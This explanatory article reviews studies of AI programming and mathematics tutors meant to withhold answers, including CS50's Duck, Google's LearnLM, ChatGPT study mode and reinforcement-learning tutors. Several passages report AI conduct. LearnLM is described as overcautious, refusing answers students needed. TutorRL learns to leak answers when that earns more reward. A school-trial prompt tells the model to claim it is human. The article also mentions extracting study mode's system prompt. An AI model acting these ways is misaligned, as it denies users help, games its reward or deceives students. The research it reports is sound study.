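The idea is plausible, but the audit doesn't compare how many solutions the same model gives to the same messages with a short prompt and with a long one. The code may have other causes. Providers train general models to be immediately helpful, and students ask for code. The system prompt also becomes a smaller part of the input as a conversation grows, so even a rule in a short prompt might lose influence. Some of the code blocks may not break the rule, which is about full answers.

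### A new model with the old rule

After the change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, replies were about a quarter more likely to contain code. Liu and colleagues had not expected this and took it as further evidence of instruction dilution. But prompt length cannot explain a difference between two models unless the prompt also grew. A simpler explanation is that a prompt's effect depends on the model, so changing the model can make code more likely even when the prompt stays the same.

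With millions of replies, the difference between the two periods is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the students, the assignments and the mix of questions may have changed between the periods, which could explain it. GPT-4o may also have put fragments into code blocks that GPT-4 would have left in a sentence, which would raise the count without giving away more solutions.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by sending one fixed set of student messages to both models with the same prompt. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level, a standard calculation gives

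$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{(0.25-0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}100$$

replies from each model. That is affordable when software does the counting. It is far more than the 50 messages that CS50 used to compare prompts in 2024, on which the two models would be expected to produce about 10 and 12 or 13 replies with code. Nobody could tell that difference from chance.

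Fine-tuning does not remove the problem, because the extra training applies to only one model. If the provider replaces that model, the developer has to train and test the new one. A prompt is easier to move, but the developer still has to check that it works on the new model.

### Four versions of the tutor

The CS50 team built a website where teaching fellows (current and former students who help teach the course) could compare two versions of the Duck at a time and pick the better tutor. They compared four versions over 2024.

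| Version | What it was |
|---|---|
| V0 | The Duck's existing system prompt |
| V1 | A stricter prompt that asked for leading questions |
| V2 | V1's prompt with four example dialogues |
| V3 | GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fine-tuned on 50 example conversations |

One of V1's added instructions covered students who ask about their own code. The model was to offer encouragement and ask questions that would help the student find the error and the next steps, without supplying either.

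The server has to send V2's examples with every message, which costs money, and Liu and colleagues worried that more than a few examples would make instruction dilution worse. Fine-tuning puts the examples into the weights instead. For V3, training went through the 50 conversations five times (five "epochs"), a far more modest effort than LearnLM's. Forty-three of the conversations were a single exchange. In some of the 50, a student asked for code and the tutor politely declined. In others, the tutor guided a student towards the fault in a program, or simply explained a concept the student wanted to understand. The examples therefore covered both when to help and when to hold back, which the team had found hard to convey in a prompt.

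### The stricter prompt's mixed reception

In summer 2024, 29 teaching fellows made 1,309 comparisons of V0 and V1 on 50 real student questions, seeing only the first reply from each. They preferred V1 on requests to write code (54% to 41%) and V0 on debugging (53% to 46%). The two were level on error messages. On conceptual questions, where there is usually no solution to withhold, the fellows most often saw no difference.

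Fellows with at least two semesters' experience liked V1 more than newer fellows did. They preferred it on debugging questions by 52% to 46%, which implies that the newer fellows chose V0 on those questions nearly two thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who had taught before the Duck existed were less inclined to favour a more helpful version.

The fellows' comments explain the split. One who preferred V1 thought students would not think critically if the tutor gave them a snippet of code. Another found V0 more considerate and more useful to a student under stress. A third felt unable to choose V1 without seeing how it would help after the student's next message. This is a weakness of the test, because a tutor that opens with a question may go on to give excellent help or none.

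The team also had GPT-4 judge the same 50 pairs, ten times each. It chose V1 in 25.5 cases and V0 in 15, with a case split when its verdicts tied. Liu and colleagues report that it agreed with human preferences 82% of the time, but they seem to use a lenient standard that counts a match with any one of three verdicts: the developers', all the fellows' or the experienced fellows'.

In their explanations, the fellows and GPT-4 both tended to fault V0 for helping too readily and V1 for helping too little. This is some evidence against instruction dilution. If V1's prompt was V0's with more instructions added, V1 should have followed its rules less well, but it held back more. A specific instruction about what to do when a student asks for help may matter more than the length of the prompt.

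### Examples and fine-tuning

In autumn 2024 the team ran a second test with whole conversations. 72 teaching fellows at Harvard and Yale played the student, talked to two versions and chose between them. They made 480 comparisons among V0, V2 and V3. At the time, OpenAI allowed fine-tuning only of GPT-4o-mini, so the team ran all three versions on that model to keep the comparison fair.

V2 and V3 each beat V0 about 60% of the time. The team also converted the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of $400 \log_{10}(0.6/0.4) \approx 70$ points. V0's confidence interval did not overlap with either of the others. V3 scored slightly higher than V2, but their intervals overlapped, so the test did not establish which was better. If each pairing had about a third of the comparisons, a 60% win rate has a margin of error of roughly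 eight percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because each fellow made several comparisons.

The second test left out V1, which makes the result hard to interpret. V2 and V3 both built on V1's stricter prompt, so the fellows may have been responding to that prompt and not to the examples or the training. V1 had done only about as well as V0 on first replies, but fellows might have liked it better once they could continue the conversation.

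### Preferred by teachers, with an unknown rate of solutions

Both tests measured preference, so a fellow might choose V3 for its tone even if both versions had given the solution. Some fellows found V3 wordy and too quick to provide complete answers, although Liu and colleagues note that it did not do this consistently. They already had software that counted code blocks and could have run it on the roughly 960 conversations from the second test, but they published no such count. There is therefore fairly good evidence that teachers thought fine-tuning made the Duck a better tutor, but almost no evidence on whether it made the Duck keep its rule more often.

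The fellows also differed from many of the Duck's users because they had no assignment due. Having recently taken the course helped them imitate a student's questions, but a student who wants the code may ask for it five times in different ways.

Later accounts can make the result sound stronger than it is. *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance* (2025) summarises it as showing that fine-tuning on small, high-quality datasets "significantly improved alignment". The abstract of *Improving AI in CS50* uses similar language, so the overstatement began with the original paper.

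*Supervised Fine-Tuning LLMs to Behave as Pedagogical Agents in Programming Education* (2025) reports a more informative test, in which experts rated particular qualities of replies from models fine-tuned to help beginners with programming errors. Fine-tuning improved ratings for Socratic guidance (teaching through questions) by up to 25.4% on errors that appear when a program runs. It also made the replies more concise but somewhat less accurate. The experts still preferred the fine-tuned models for teaching, so a test that recorded only their preference would have missed the loss of accuracy.

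### The Duck since the audit

By the time of the 2025 workshop, 317,000 people had used the Duck and sent it 15 million prompts. CS50 also reported that students asked teaching fellows an average of 0.28 questions each with AI available, compared with 0.89 without it, and attended 30% of available office hours instead of 51%. Students seem to have taken many questions to the Duck instead of people. The Duck's failures therefore matter more, because teaching fellows have fewer chances to notice a student who is relying on it for code.

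The workshop slides repeated the audit and the preference results without new measurements. CS50's page about the Duck lists two research papers, and *Improving AI in CS50* is the more recent, so the rates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o appear to be the latest available. Both models are now old. Newer ones do better on tests of following a developer's rules, but the switch to GPT-4o showed that a newer model can also write more code for students.

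The course no longer relies on the prompt alone. Malan told Larkin in September 2026 that written instructions by themselves tend "not to be sufficient". The course's code now evaluates each reply before the student sees it, and sometimes rejects it or has the model try again. This could reduce the number of solutions that reach students even if the model is no better at following its prompt. A future audit would also have to count the rejected drafts to tell whether the model had improved.

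## LearnLM and ChatGPT study mode: two ways to build teaching into a general assistant

Apart from one small fine-tuning experiment, CS50's staff could change only the text and software around OpenAI's models. The companies that train general models can change the models too. Google trained teaching behaviour into an experimental model, LearnLM, and then into Gemini, its general assistant. OpenAI wrote a system prompt for ChatGPT's study mode, which students can switch on and off.

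### Google's first tutor

Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, described LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Gemini 1.0 fine-tuned to tutor one student at a time. They had tried prompting first. A prompt could get the model to ask for a student's grade level and adjust its vocabulary, but they found most teaching too nuanced to write down as instructions. Prompting also gave inconsistent results, which they put down to the model's earlier training as an assistant. That training limits how far a prompt can change the model's behaviour.

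To decide how the tutor should behave, the team held workshops with 60 students and 34 teachers and interviewed other educators. The resulting principles included encouraging students, checking what they understood and not giving away solutions too early. The team then needed training conversations that followed these principles. Recorded chats between paid tutors and learners proved to be of limited use, so it made most of its own in three ways:

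- In the role-play conversations, one model played the student and another the tutor. If the student model was about to make a mistake, the tutor model's prompt included that fact, so the tutor could respond to the mistake without having to detect it. Researchers filtered and edited the results.
- Other conversations started from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and its human-written solutions. Each step of a solution became a question from the tutor, and a model wrote the student's replies, some of them wrong. The written solutions helped keep the mathematics correct.
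- Teachers wrote a small number of "golden" conversations, with some help from a model. Each had a lesson, a short description of a student and a list of teaching behaviours to demonstrate. The team gave these extra weight in training the final model.

The conversations with more human writing mainly taught the model style, such as when to pause or offer encouragement. The more synthetic conversations filled gaps in substance, such as how to identify and correct a mistake.

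The training improved teaching without improving accuracy. Educators preferred LearnLM-Tutor to a prompted Gemini 1.0 on most of the teaching qualities the team measured. Its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics matched Gemini Pro's. In tutoring conversations, raters fully verified 93% of LearnLM-Tutor's factual replies and 96% of prompted Gemini's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

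The advantage soon shrank as general models improved. An earlier version of the tutor, built on Google's older PaLM 2, was far better than PaLM 2 itself on many of the team's measures. When the team applied much the same training to Gemini 1.0, the tutor's lead over a prompted Gemini 1.0 was much smaller.

### From one way of teaching to many

By December 2024 the Google team had changed its method and trained a new LearnLM to teach in whatever way its system prompt described, which it called "pedagogical instruction following". After hearing from schools, companies and government agencies that wanted to use its models, the team had concluded that it could not arrive at a single definition of good teaching, because behaviour that suits one age group, subject or culture may be wrong for another. These users mostly wanted a tutor that would reliably follow their own instructions.

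Suppose a student writes "I got 8, is that right?" and 8 is correct. In one training example the tutor asks how the student got 8, and in another the tutor says yes and moves on. If the input is otherwise the same, the model can do no better than give each reply a probability of 50%, which adds $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ to the loss for each example.

Each example could instead begin with a different system prompt. One tells the tutor to ask for the student's reasoning before confirming an answer, and the other to confirm correct answers quickly. The model can then bring the loss close to zero by using the prompt to predict which reply comes next, so training rewards it for using the prompt. If both examples began with the same vague prompt, such as "be a good tutor", the loss would stay at about 0.69.

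Specific prompts also kept the tutoring examples from conflicting with Gemini's ordinary training, in which the model should usually answer a question directly.

The drawback of the new method is that the model's teaching depends on what the developer or teacher remembers to write, and better training in following instructions can't enforce a rule that was left out. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) examined prompts that teachers wrote for their own classes in a school pilot. Only 29.8% contained any explicit restriction on the AI's behaviour, and 19.6% included an instruction not to give direct answers. The teachers knew that the platform's own prompt already made the AI a tutor, so some may have thought a rule unnecessary.

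### What the expert preferences measured

The team tested the new LearnLM, built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, against the leading models of October 2024. Educators played students in 49 scenarios, such as needing help with a homework problem. Each educator talked to LearnLM and one other model in random order, without knowing which was which. Both models received the same system prompt, study material and opening message. Other teaching experts then read the two conversations and used a seven-point scale to rate which tutor was better. The team collected 2,360 conversations and 10,192 assessments.

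The experts preferred LearnLM by an average of 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures measure the strength of the preference, not how many more comparisons LearnLM won. If 100% is the strongest possible preference, as seems likely, 13% is about 0.4 points on a scale from −3 to +3. That average could come from many slight preferences, or from strong ones that mostly cancelled out.

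Only the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro comes close to measuring the effect of the added training. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from LearnLM in almost every way, including who trained them and on what data. All of these models are now obsolete, but the result still shows that a model can follow teaching prompts better after training on examples of them.

The educators who had played the students favoured LearnLM less strongly. They preferred it to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and either of the other two models. In a sample of their explanations, they mentioned giving away answers in 34% of those that favoured LearnLM and 19% of those that favoured another model. This suggests LearnLM was better at withholding answers, but the percentages don't measure how often each model gave them away. One educator, though, thought LearnLM was too reluctant to give an answer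 that the student clearly needed.

The test involved no real students and did not measure learning. The team acknowledged that it was unclear how well its ratings would correspond to learning outcomes.

### LearnLM becomes part of Gemini

Google soon stopped keeping its teaching model separate from Gemini. It added some of LearnLM's improvements to Gemini 2.0 in December 2024. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025) reported that Google had since added LearnLM's teaching capabilities to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Developers could then benefit from the training by prompting an ordinary Gemini model.

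The 2025 evaluation again used educators as students and separate experts as judges. The experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to its competitors in 73.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. This result does not show how much the teaching data contributed, because the evaluation did not include a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro trained without that data.

The people playing students and the judges again disagreed. The educators in the student role ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro level with ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, for helping them reach their goals, but experts who read the same conversations ranked Gemini first. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was no good as a tutor. Students who choose their own tool may not pick the one that teachers rate highest.

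Experts considered Gemini 2.5 Pro the best tutor, but it was not the best at catching students' mistakes. In a mathematics test from Khan Academy, models had to judge whether a student's answer was right. Gemini had the highest overall accuracy, at 87.4%, but it identified only 80.1% of the wrong answers, compared with 80.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### A supervised trial in five UK schools

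Google and Eedi, a company that runs a mathematics platform for schools, tested LearnLM in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes the trial, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. The students worked through short units of four-option multiple-choice questions. Every wrong option corresponded to a known misconception, so the platform could often identify a student's misconception from the answer alone.

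When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. It gave 91 students a prewritten hint about their mistake. The other 74 entered a chat, and the platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or LearnLM. One of 17 experienced tutors read each LearnLM draft and approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw anything. The table shows how students did afterwards, adjusted for their earlier performance.

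| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best test of learning. A tutor can raise the first figure just by telling the student which option to pick, but that would not help the student answer a question on a new topic.

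On the next topic, the supervised LearnLM chats led human tutors alone by 5.5 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from −1.4 to +12.4, and the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. This is good evidence that supervised LearnLM was not much worse than a human tutor, but weak evidence that it was better. Its advantage over written hints was clearer, at 10.1 points with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4.

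The comparison with human tutors is probably less certain than the interval suggests. The estimate uses 704 chats with at most 74 students. Answers from the same student tend to be alike, and the published analysis seems to account for this only by adjusting for earlier performance. The estimate also excludes chats if the student did not try the next topic that day. Students went on to the next topic after 328 of 467 LearnLM chats (70%) and 376 of 504 human chats (75%). That gap may be due to chance, but if struggling students were more likely to stop after a LearnLM chat than after a human one, the estimate would overstate LearnLM's performance.

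### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% including those they edited by only one or two characters. Most of these small edits removed or replaced an emoji.

The most common reason for changing a draft was pace, which accounted for 44.3% of all edits. LearnLM's drafts often included more questions after a student had found the right answer and wanted to move on. In one case, the tutor replaced a question about why option A was correct with an explanation. All five tutors the researchers interviewed described this problem. Without a human tutor to step in, a frustrated student might well have given up on LearnLM. CS50's Duck had tended toward the opposite fault of helping too much.

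Another 33.6% of the edits improved clarity, and 19.5% changed the tone. The model lacked some context, such as the fact that a tutor had already helped the same student twice.

After the trial, the tutors reviewed the 926 drafts they had changed and found no harmful content and five factual errors. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. Another told a student that they had chosen "Certain" when they had chosen "Impossible". The researchers give the error rate as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts, but it was about 0.5% of the drafts reviewed. The 0.1% figure is correct only if the tutors let no errors through during live lessons. Even if a review of all 3,617 drafts had found no harmful content, the true rate could still be about one in 1,200.

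### What a supervised trial can establish

In the trial, LearnLM wrote drafts that experienced teachers were usually willing to send, and students did well when those teachers decided what was sent. Tutors also thought the arrangement made it easier to help several students at once, though the trial was not designed to measure how much time it saved. This is useful evidence for schools that plan to have a person review the model's messages.

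The trial provides much less evidence about LearnLM on its own, because about a quarter of the model's drafts were changed before they reached students, and each edit also affected the conversation that followed. The trial also gives no rate of answer leakage. Students were working on ordinary lessons with teachers at the other end of the chat, and the researchers did not have anyone try to trick the model into giving an answer. They wrote instructions for students they expected to be rude or bored, such as those who ask to leave, but deliberate attempts to defeat the tutor are a different problem.

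Although it had been trained for teaching, LearnLM, in this case a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, still ran under a detailed prompt that set its tone, told it to ask one question at a time and ended with "Do not give the student the answer." The prompt also included the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception and a worked explanation of the correct answer. As in Turkey, the developers had supplied much of what the tutor needed to be accurate. The trial had no third group using ordinary Gemini with the same prompt, so it could not show what the fine-tuning added.

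The prompt instructed the model not to let students know it was a bot, and it included a sample reply to rude students stating that they were talking to a real person. This was partly true during the trial, because a tutor read every message, and students had learned beforehand that tutors might use AI. Without that supervision, the reply would be a lie and the instruction would be hard to defend.

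### Study mode as a system prompt

OpenAI launched study mode on 29 July 2025. According to *Introducing study mode* (OpenAI, 2025), the feature runs on "custom system instructions" that the company wrote with teachers and scientists. OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to ask guiding questions, give hints, break explanations into manageable parts and check the student's understanding. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) tried several ways of getting ChatGPT to reveal the system prompt. Each produced the same text, which suggests it was the real prompt.

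OpenAI chose a prompt for study mode because it could change the wording quickly in response to feedback, and it accepted that this would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". Jurenka and colleagues had turned away from prompting a year earlier because of the same inconsistency. OpenAI planned to train the teaching behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked.

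The two approaches were more similar than they sound. The later LearnLM also needed a system prompt that specified how to teach, and ChatGPT could follow study mode's prompt only because OpenAI had trained its models to follow instructions in general. Google added training on teaching instructions in particular.

A reviewer for the education site Edutopia found study mode uneven, as OpenAI had predicted. It sometimes gave so much information that the reviewer struggled to keep up, and in a few sessions it implied that the reviewer had mastered material they plainly had not. It did better when asked to slow down and check that the reviewer understood, but a beginner may not know to ask.

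If a student in study mode demands the answer, ChatGPT is meant to explain that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). But students could turn study mode off mid-conversation and ask ordinary ChatGPT. Google and Anthropic have offered similar features, called Guided Learning and learning mode respectively.

### Study mode for teenagers in late 2026

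In August 2026, OpenAI extended study mode with features for younger users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that the company turns on automatically for anyone its system estimates to be under 18. When a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, this version shows a homework reminder that points them towards study mode. The teenager or a parent can also set "Study Hours", during which new chats start in study mode.

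These features make users more likely to use study mode but don't require it. The help page *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the product as "the same capable ChatGPT" with extra tools and protections, and says that homework reminders "may suggest" study mode.

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's can have new chats start in study mode, either always or during set hours. Both settings are off by default and do not apply to chats within Projects (folders for related work) or with GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT). The teenager cannot change the parent's setting while the accounts are linked. But the setting controls only how a chat begins, and OpenAI does not describe any way to stop the teenager from leaving study mode after that.

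The parental controls do include one firm limit, "quiet hours", when the linked account cannot use ChatGPT at all. OpenAI's software can enforce these hours without relying on the model to interpret a rule. But the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the limit, and OpenAI then notifies the parent. Parents cannot read the conversations, so they would not see an answer that ChatGPT had given in an ordinary chat.

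OpenAI did not say in its August announcement whether it had carried out its plan to train study mode's behaviour into its main models. System prompts are still part of its approach. *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes OpenAI's system for measuring how its models affect students, which includes using system instructions to refine the models' behaviour. OpenAI also reports "promising gains in student performance" from its early evaluation of tools like study mode, but gives no figures in the August announcement.

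### When students can switch the tutor off

The value of a rule that students can switch off depends on how often they do so. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*. They built a programming tutor with a "See Solution" button and prompted it to explain concepts without writing any code. Pressing the button sent the problem to the same model, GPT-4o, with a second prompt requesting a correct solution. In autumn 2024, 885 students on a large introductory course used the tutor for three short exercises in one lab. Their instructors told them they were free to use the button.

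Half of the students never pressed the button to ask for the solution, 18% used it on one problem, 18% on two and 14% on all three. Across all the problems, students asked for the solution a little under a third of the time.

This sets a limit on what a better-behaved model can achieve. Let $u$ be the share of problems on which a student switches the rule off, and $\ell$ the chance that the tutor gives away the answer when the rule is on. The share of problems on which the student gets the answer from the tool is

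$$u + (1-u)\,\ell.$$

With $u = 0.32$ and $\ell = 0.05$, the result is about 35%. If the developer trains the model to leak answers only a fifth as often ($\ell = 0.01$), the result falls to about 33%. The real benefit may be even smaller, because the students who would have pressed the tutor hardest for an answer are the most likely to use the button.

Students who used the button on all three problems averaged 66 in the course's supervised exams, while those who used it less or not at all averaged 72 or 73. Students in the lowest quarter of the class were twice as likely to use it every time as those in the highest quarter. This suggests that an optional rule gives the least protection to the students who may need it most. It does not show that seeing solutions harmed them, since struggling students had more reason to look.

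The records only partly support the common explanation that students asked for solutions because of time pressure. Of the students who started on the day the lab opened, 35% used the button. Among those who started later, the share stayed close to 50%, even on the last day. Overall, Kapoor and colleagues found no significant link between when students started and whether they asked for a solution.

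Many students had better reasons for using the button than avoiding work. Some checked an answer they had already found, worked backwards from the solution or looked only after several failed attempts. Others admitted they lacked self-control, and one asked the instructors, "don't give us the option to be lazy". Of those who didn't use the button, some wanted to solve the problems themselves and some felt that looking would be cheating, although the instructors had allowed it.

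The rates could be quite different elsewhere. The exercises counted for only 0.1% of the course grade, so students had little to gain from a correct answer. On the other hand, the guarded tutor received the problem description only if students supplied it, while the solution prompt included it. This made the tutor less helpful and may have pushed students towards the button. The instructions for the first exercise also told students to ask the tutor to write the code, which it would refuse to do.

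### Removing the switch

A developer could remove the button, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that a tutor that seems too restrictive may drive students to ordinary chatbots, where teachers can't see what they ask. Keeping the button gives the course a record of who wants solutions and when, which teachers could use to find students who need help. Their study can't show which design is better, because every student had the button.

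One university instructor's experience suggests that removing it would change little. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a tutor that asked questions and withheld answers in a course of about fifteen students. It worked very well for students who were willing to engage but was useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away".

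This is one instructor's account of a small class, but the argument does not depend on class size. A hints-only rule limits one tool, and students can usually open another. The practice sessions in Turkey were an exception, because the laptops could open only the tutoring site. Study mode is the opposite extreme, because students can get an unrestricted model without leaving the page.

Even a rule that students can get around may be worth having as a default. Half of Kapoor and colleagues' students never asked for a solution, though it was one click away and carried no penalty. Instructors interviewed for *Relying on LLMs* (2026) knew that students could easily get around such restrictions, but still wanted them on by default for programming quizzes and for writing, where students most often want a finished product and teachers want them to do the work themselves.

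For graded work, the instructor of the fifteen-student course stopped relying on the tutor's restrictions. Students may use AI to produce their simulations but must explain and defend the work in a one-to-one conversation.

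## Open tutoring models and students who insist on the answer

A student with no other chatbot available may try to talk the tutor into giving the answer. In April 2026, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, published a test of how often this works. It included three tutoring models that other research groups had trained and released for anyone to download. Schools can run models like these on their own computers, without sending students' messages to a provider. The groups also described their training in detail, so readers can compare what each method taught the model with how the model behaved when pressed for the answer.

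### Learning from teaching dialogues

For *MathDial*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) wanted tutoring conversations good enough to train on. Recording real lessons raises privacy problems, so they hired 91 people with teaching experience to tutor a simulated student by text. To give the student a believable mistake, they had ChatGPT solve each GSM8K math word problem 50 times and picked the most common wrong solution. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, then played a student who had made that mistake. The teacher could see the correct solution and, before writing each message, had to choose a type of move, such as directing the student to the next step, probing their reasoning or simply telling them.

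This produced 2,861 conversations, which the team used for supervised fine-tuning of several small open models. The model's input included the problem, the correct solution and the student's wrong solution. To see which of these helped most, the team used BLEU, a measure of word overlap, to compare the model's replies with the teachers' own. The score was 8.0 with none of the three, 8.3 with only the wrong solution, 8.6 with only the problem and 9.5 with only the correct solution. All three together scored 9.7, so nearly all of the benefit came from the correct solution.

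Expert graders judged 89% of the fine-tuned model's replies correct, compared with 43% of ChatGPT's. Each tutor also taught the simulated student for up to ten turns. The fine-tuned model told the student the final answer in 4% of conversations and ChatGPT did so in 32%, but the student reached the answer less often with the fine-tuned model (39% against 53%). A third "tutor" was a program that could only repeat "What is the next step?", so it was the only one of the three guaranteed not to give away an answer. The student solved 25% of the problems with it.

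Fine-tuning on these conversations also teaches the model when teachers give in. The teachers told students more as a conversation went on, usually because the student was stuck, and in about 14% of conversations they revealed most of the answer. That is often good teaching. But a student who refuses to try looks much like one who is stuck, so a model that has learned to tell stuck students more may also give the answer to students who refuse to try.

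*SocraticLM* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human teachers with GPT-4, which played a student, a teacher and a "dean" who checked the teacher's messages and rewrote any that fell short. In one example, the student has overlooked that a character read twice as many pages today as yesterday, and the teacher asks what 12 times 2 is. The dean objects that this skips over the student's mistake, and changes the question to how many pages the character read today. The team generated 35,000 dialogues this way, about twelve times as many as MathDial has.

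Training on the dialogues alone halved the GSM8K accuracy of the underlying model, ChatGLM3-6B, from 62.4% to 31.2%. A second round of training on ordinary problem-solving, with about a tenth as much data, brought it back up to 60.6%. Mixing the two kinds of data in one round left accuracy at 15.9%, lower than training on the dialogues alone. Google mixed its tutoring data into Gemini's ordinary training and reported no such loss, but it had a much larger model and far more ordinary data to mix in.

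The balance of training examples also affected how well the tutor judged answers. Liu, Huang and colleagues added 22,000 short exchanges covering wrong answers, right answers, questions and irrelevant remarks. The finished tutor recognised 98% of correct student answers, but a version trained without the examples of correct answers recognised only 58%. Its training data still included 10,000 examples of a teacher responding to a wrong answer, so it too often treated correct answers as mistakes.

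### A reward for withholding the answer

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to score whole conversations by how they turned out, which imitation training never does. They needed no example dialogues. Their model, which later studies call TutorRL, was built on Alibaba's general model Qwen2.5-7B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B played the student. The tutor held eight complete conversations about each problem drawn from a training set of 10,000.

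After each conversation, the student model answered the problem several times, and the share of correct answers became the solve rate, $r_{\text{sol}}$. A judge model then read the conversation and decided whether the tutor had leaked the answer and whether it had been helpful. The judge made each decision twice. If all four verdicts were favourable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ was 1; otherwise it was 0. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

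$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda,$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the penalty for a conversation that the judge rejects.

Suppose that in one conversation the tutor states the answer and the student then gets it right every time, for a reward of $1-\lambda$. In another, the tutor gives only hints and the student gets it right 40% of the time, for a reward of 0.4. With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), stating the answer earns the higher reward, 1 compared with 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.75$, it earns only 0.25, less than the reward for hints. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, every accepted conversation scores higher than every rejected one, because accepted conversations score at least 0 and rejected ones score at most $1-\lambda$, which is negative.

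The training method compares each conversation's score with those of the other seven on the same problem and makes the tutor's messages in the above-average conversations more likely. If the judge rejects all eight, the penalty lowers every score equally and doesn't affect the comparison. Training then favours whichever conversation left the student with the highest solve rate, even if the tutor simply gave the answer.

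The team tested the tutors on 500 new problems and used a different model to judge leakage. The middle column shows how much the student's solve rate rose after the conversation.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
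| Trained with λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained with λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

A higher penalty generally reduced both leakage and student success. But the tutor leaked more at λ = 1 than at 0.75, so small differences between rows probably reflect chance in the training runs. Even at λ = 1.5, where a conversation with a leak can never score higher than an accepted one, the tutor leaked in about one conversation in nineteen.

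Like the practice marks in the Turkish trial, the solve rate can rise without learning, because the student model answers the same problem with the conversation still in its input and can copy the answer from it. Much of the 36-point rise at λ = 0 may come from copying, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues note that measuring learning would require a later test on new problems. They used one simulated student and no real students.

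LearnLM gave away the answer least, but the student improved little with it. The team suggests that LearnLM may be too strict about withholding answers when a student needs more direct help. The human tutors in the UK trial had a similar complaint about LearnLM's drafts.

Reinforcement learning reduced the model's math accuracy less than imitation did. One version of TutorRL scored 86.1% on GSM8K, compared with 86.8% before training. Fine-tuning the same base model to imitate the conversations that the judges had accepted lowered its score to 79.5%. On a separate tutoring benchmark, however, the λ = 0.75 version of TutorRL solved 79% of problems, compared with 87% for the original model.

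### Human tutoring and the case against prompts

All three models learned from simulated students, and only MathDial had human teachers. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) used recordings of real lessons from Polygence, a company that pairs school students with expert tutors for research projects lasting several months. The team drew on more than 100,000 hours of tutoring in over 150 subjects to fine-tune Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both are closed models, so TeachLM is open only in that its makers have described how they trained it.

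One argument is that prompts cannot encode teaching skill. Good teaching depends on the learner, the subject and the student's goals, and on this view no finite set of rules can cover every combination. A rule written for one situation soon needs an exception for another. Examples of real teaching can show a model what an experienced tutor does without anyone having to put it into words.

In 2024 Polygence built a tutor called PolyPilot from GPT-4 and an increasingly elaborate set of prompts, and collected detailed feedback from more than 70 users. New situations kept requiring new instructions. Even simple instructions, such as to vary the number of questions or avoid a "wall of text", worked only some of the time. The company then tried newer models and gave them retrieved examples of good tutoring, but concluded in early 2025 that prompting was still not enough.

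This is good evidence that one experienced team could not get what it wanted from the models of 2024 by prompting. The general argument is weaker, because a prompt does not have to cover every situation. The model fills in the gaps from its earlier training. Fine-tuning data is also finite, so a fine-tuned model has to generalise to students who are not in that data. Experiments are needed to find out which method generalises better.

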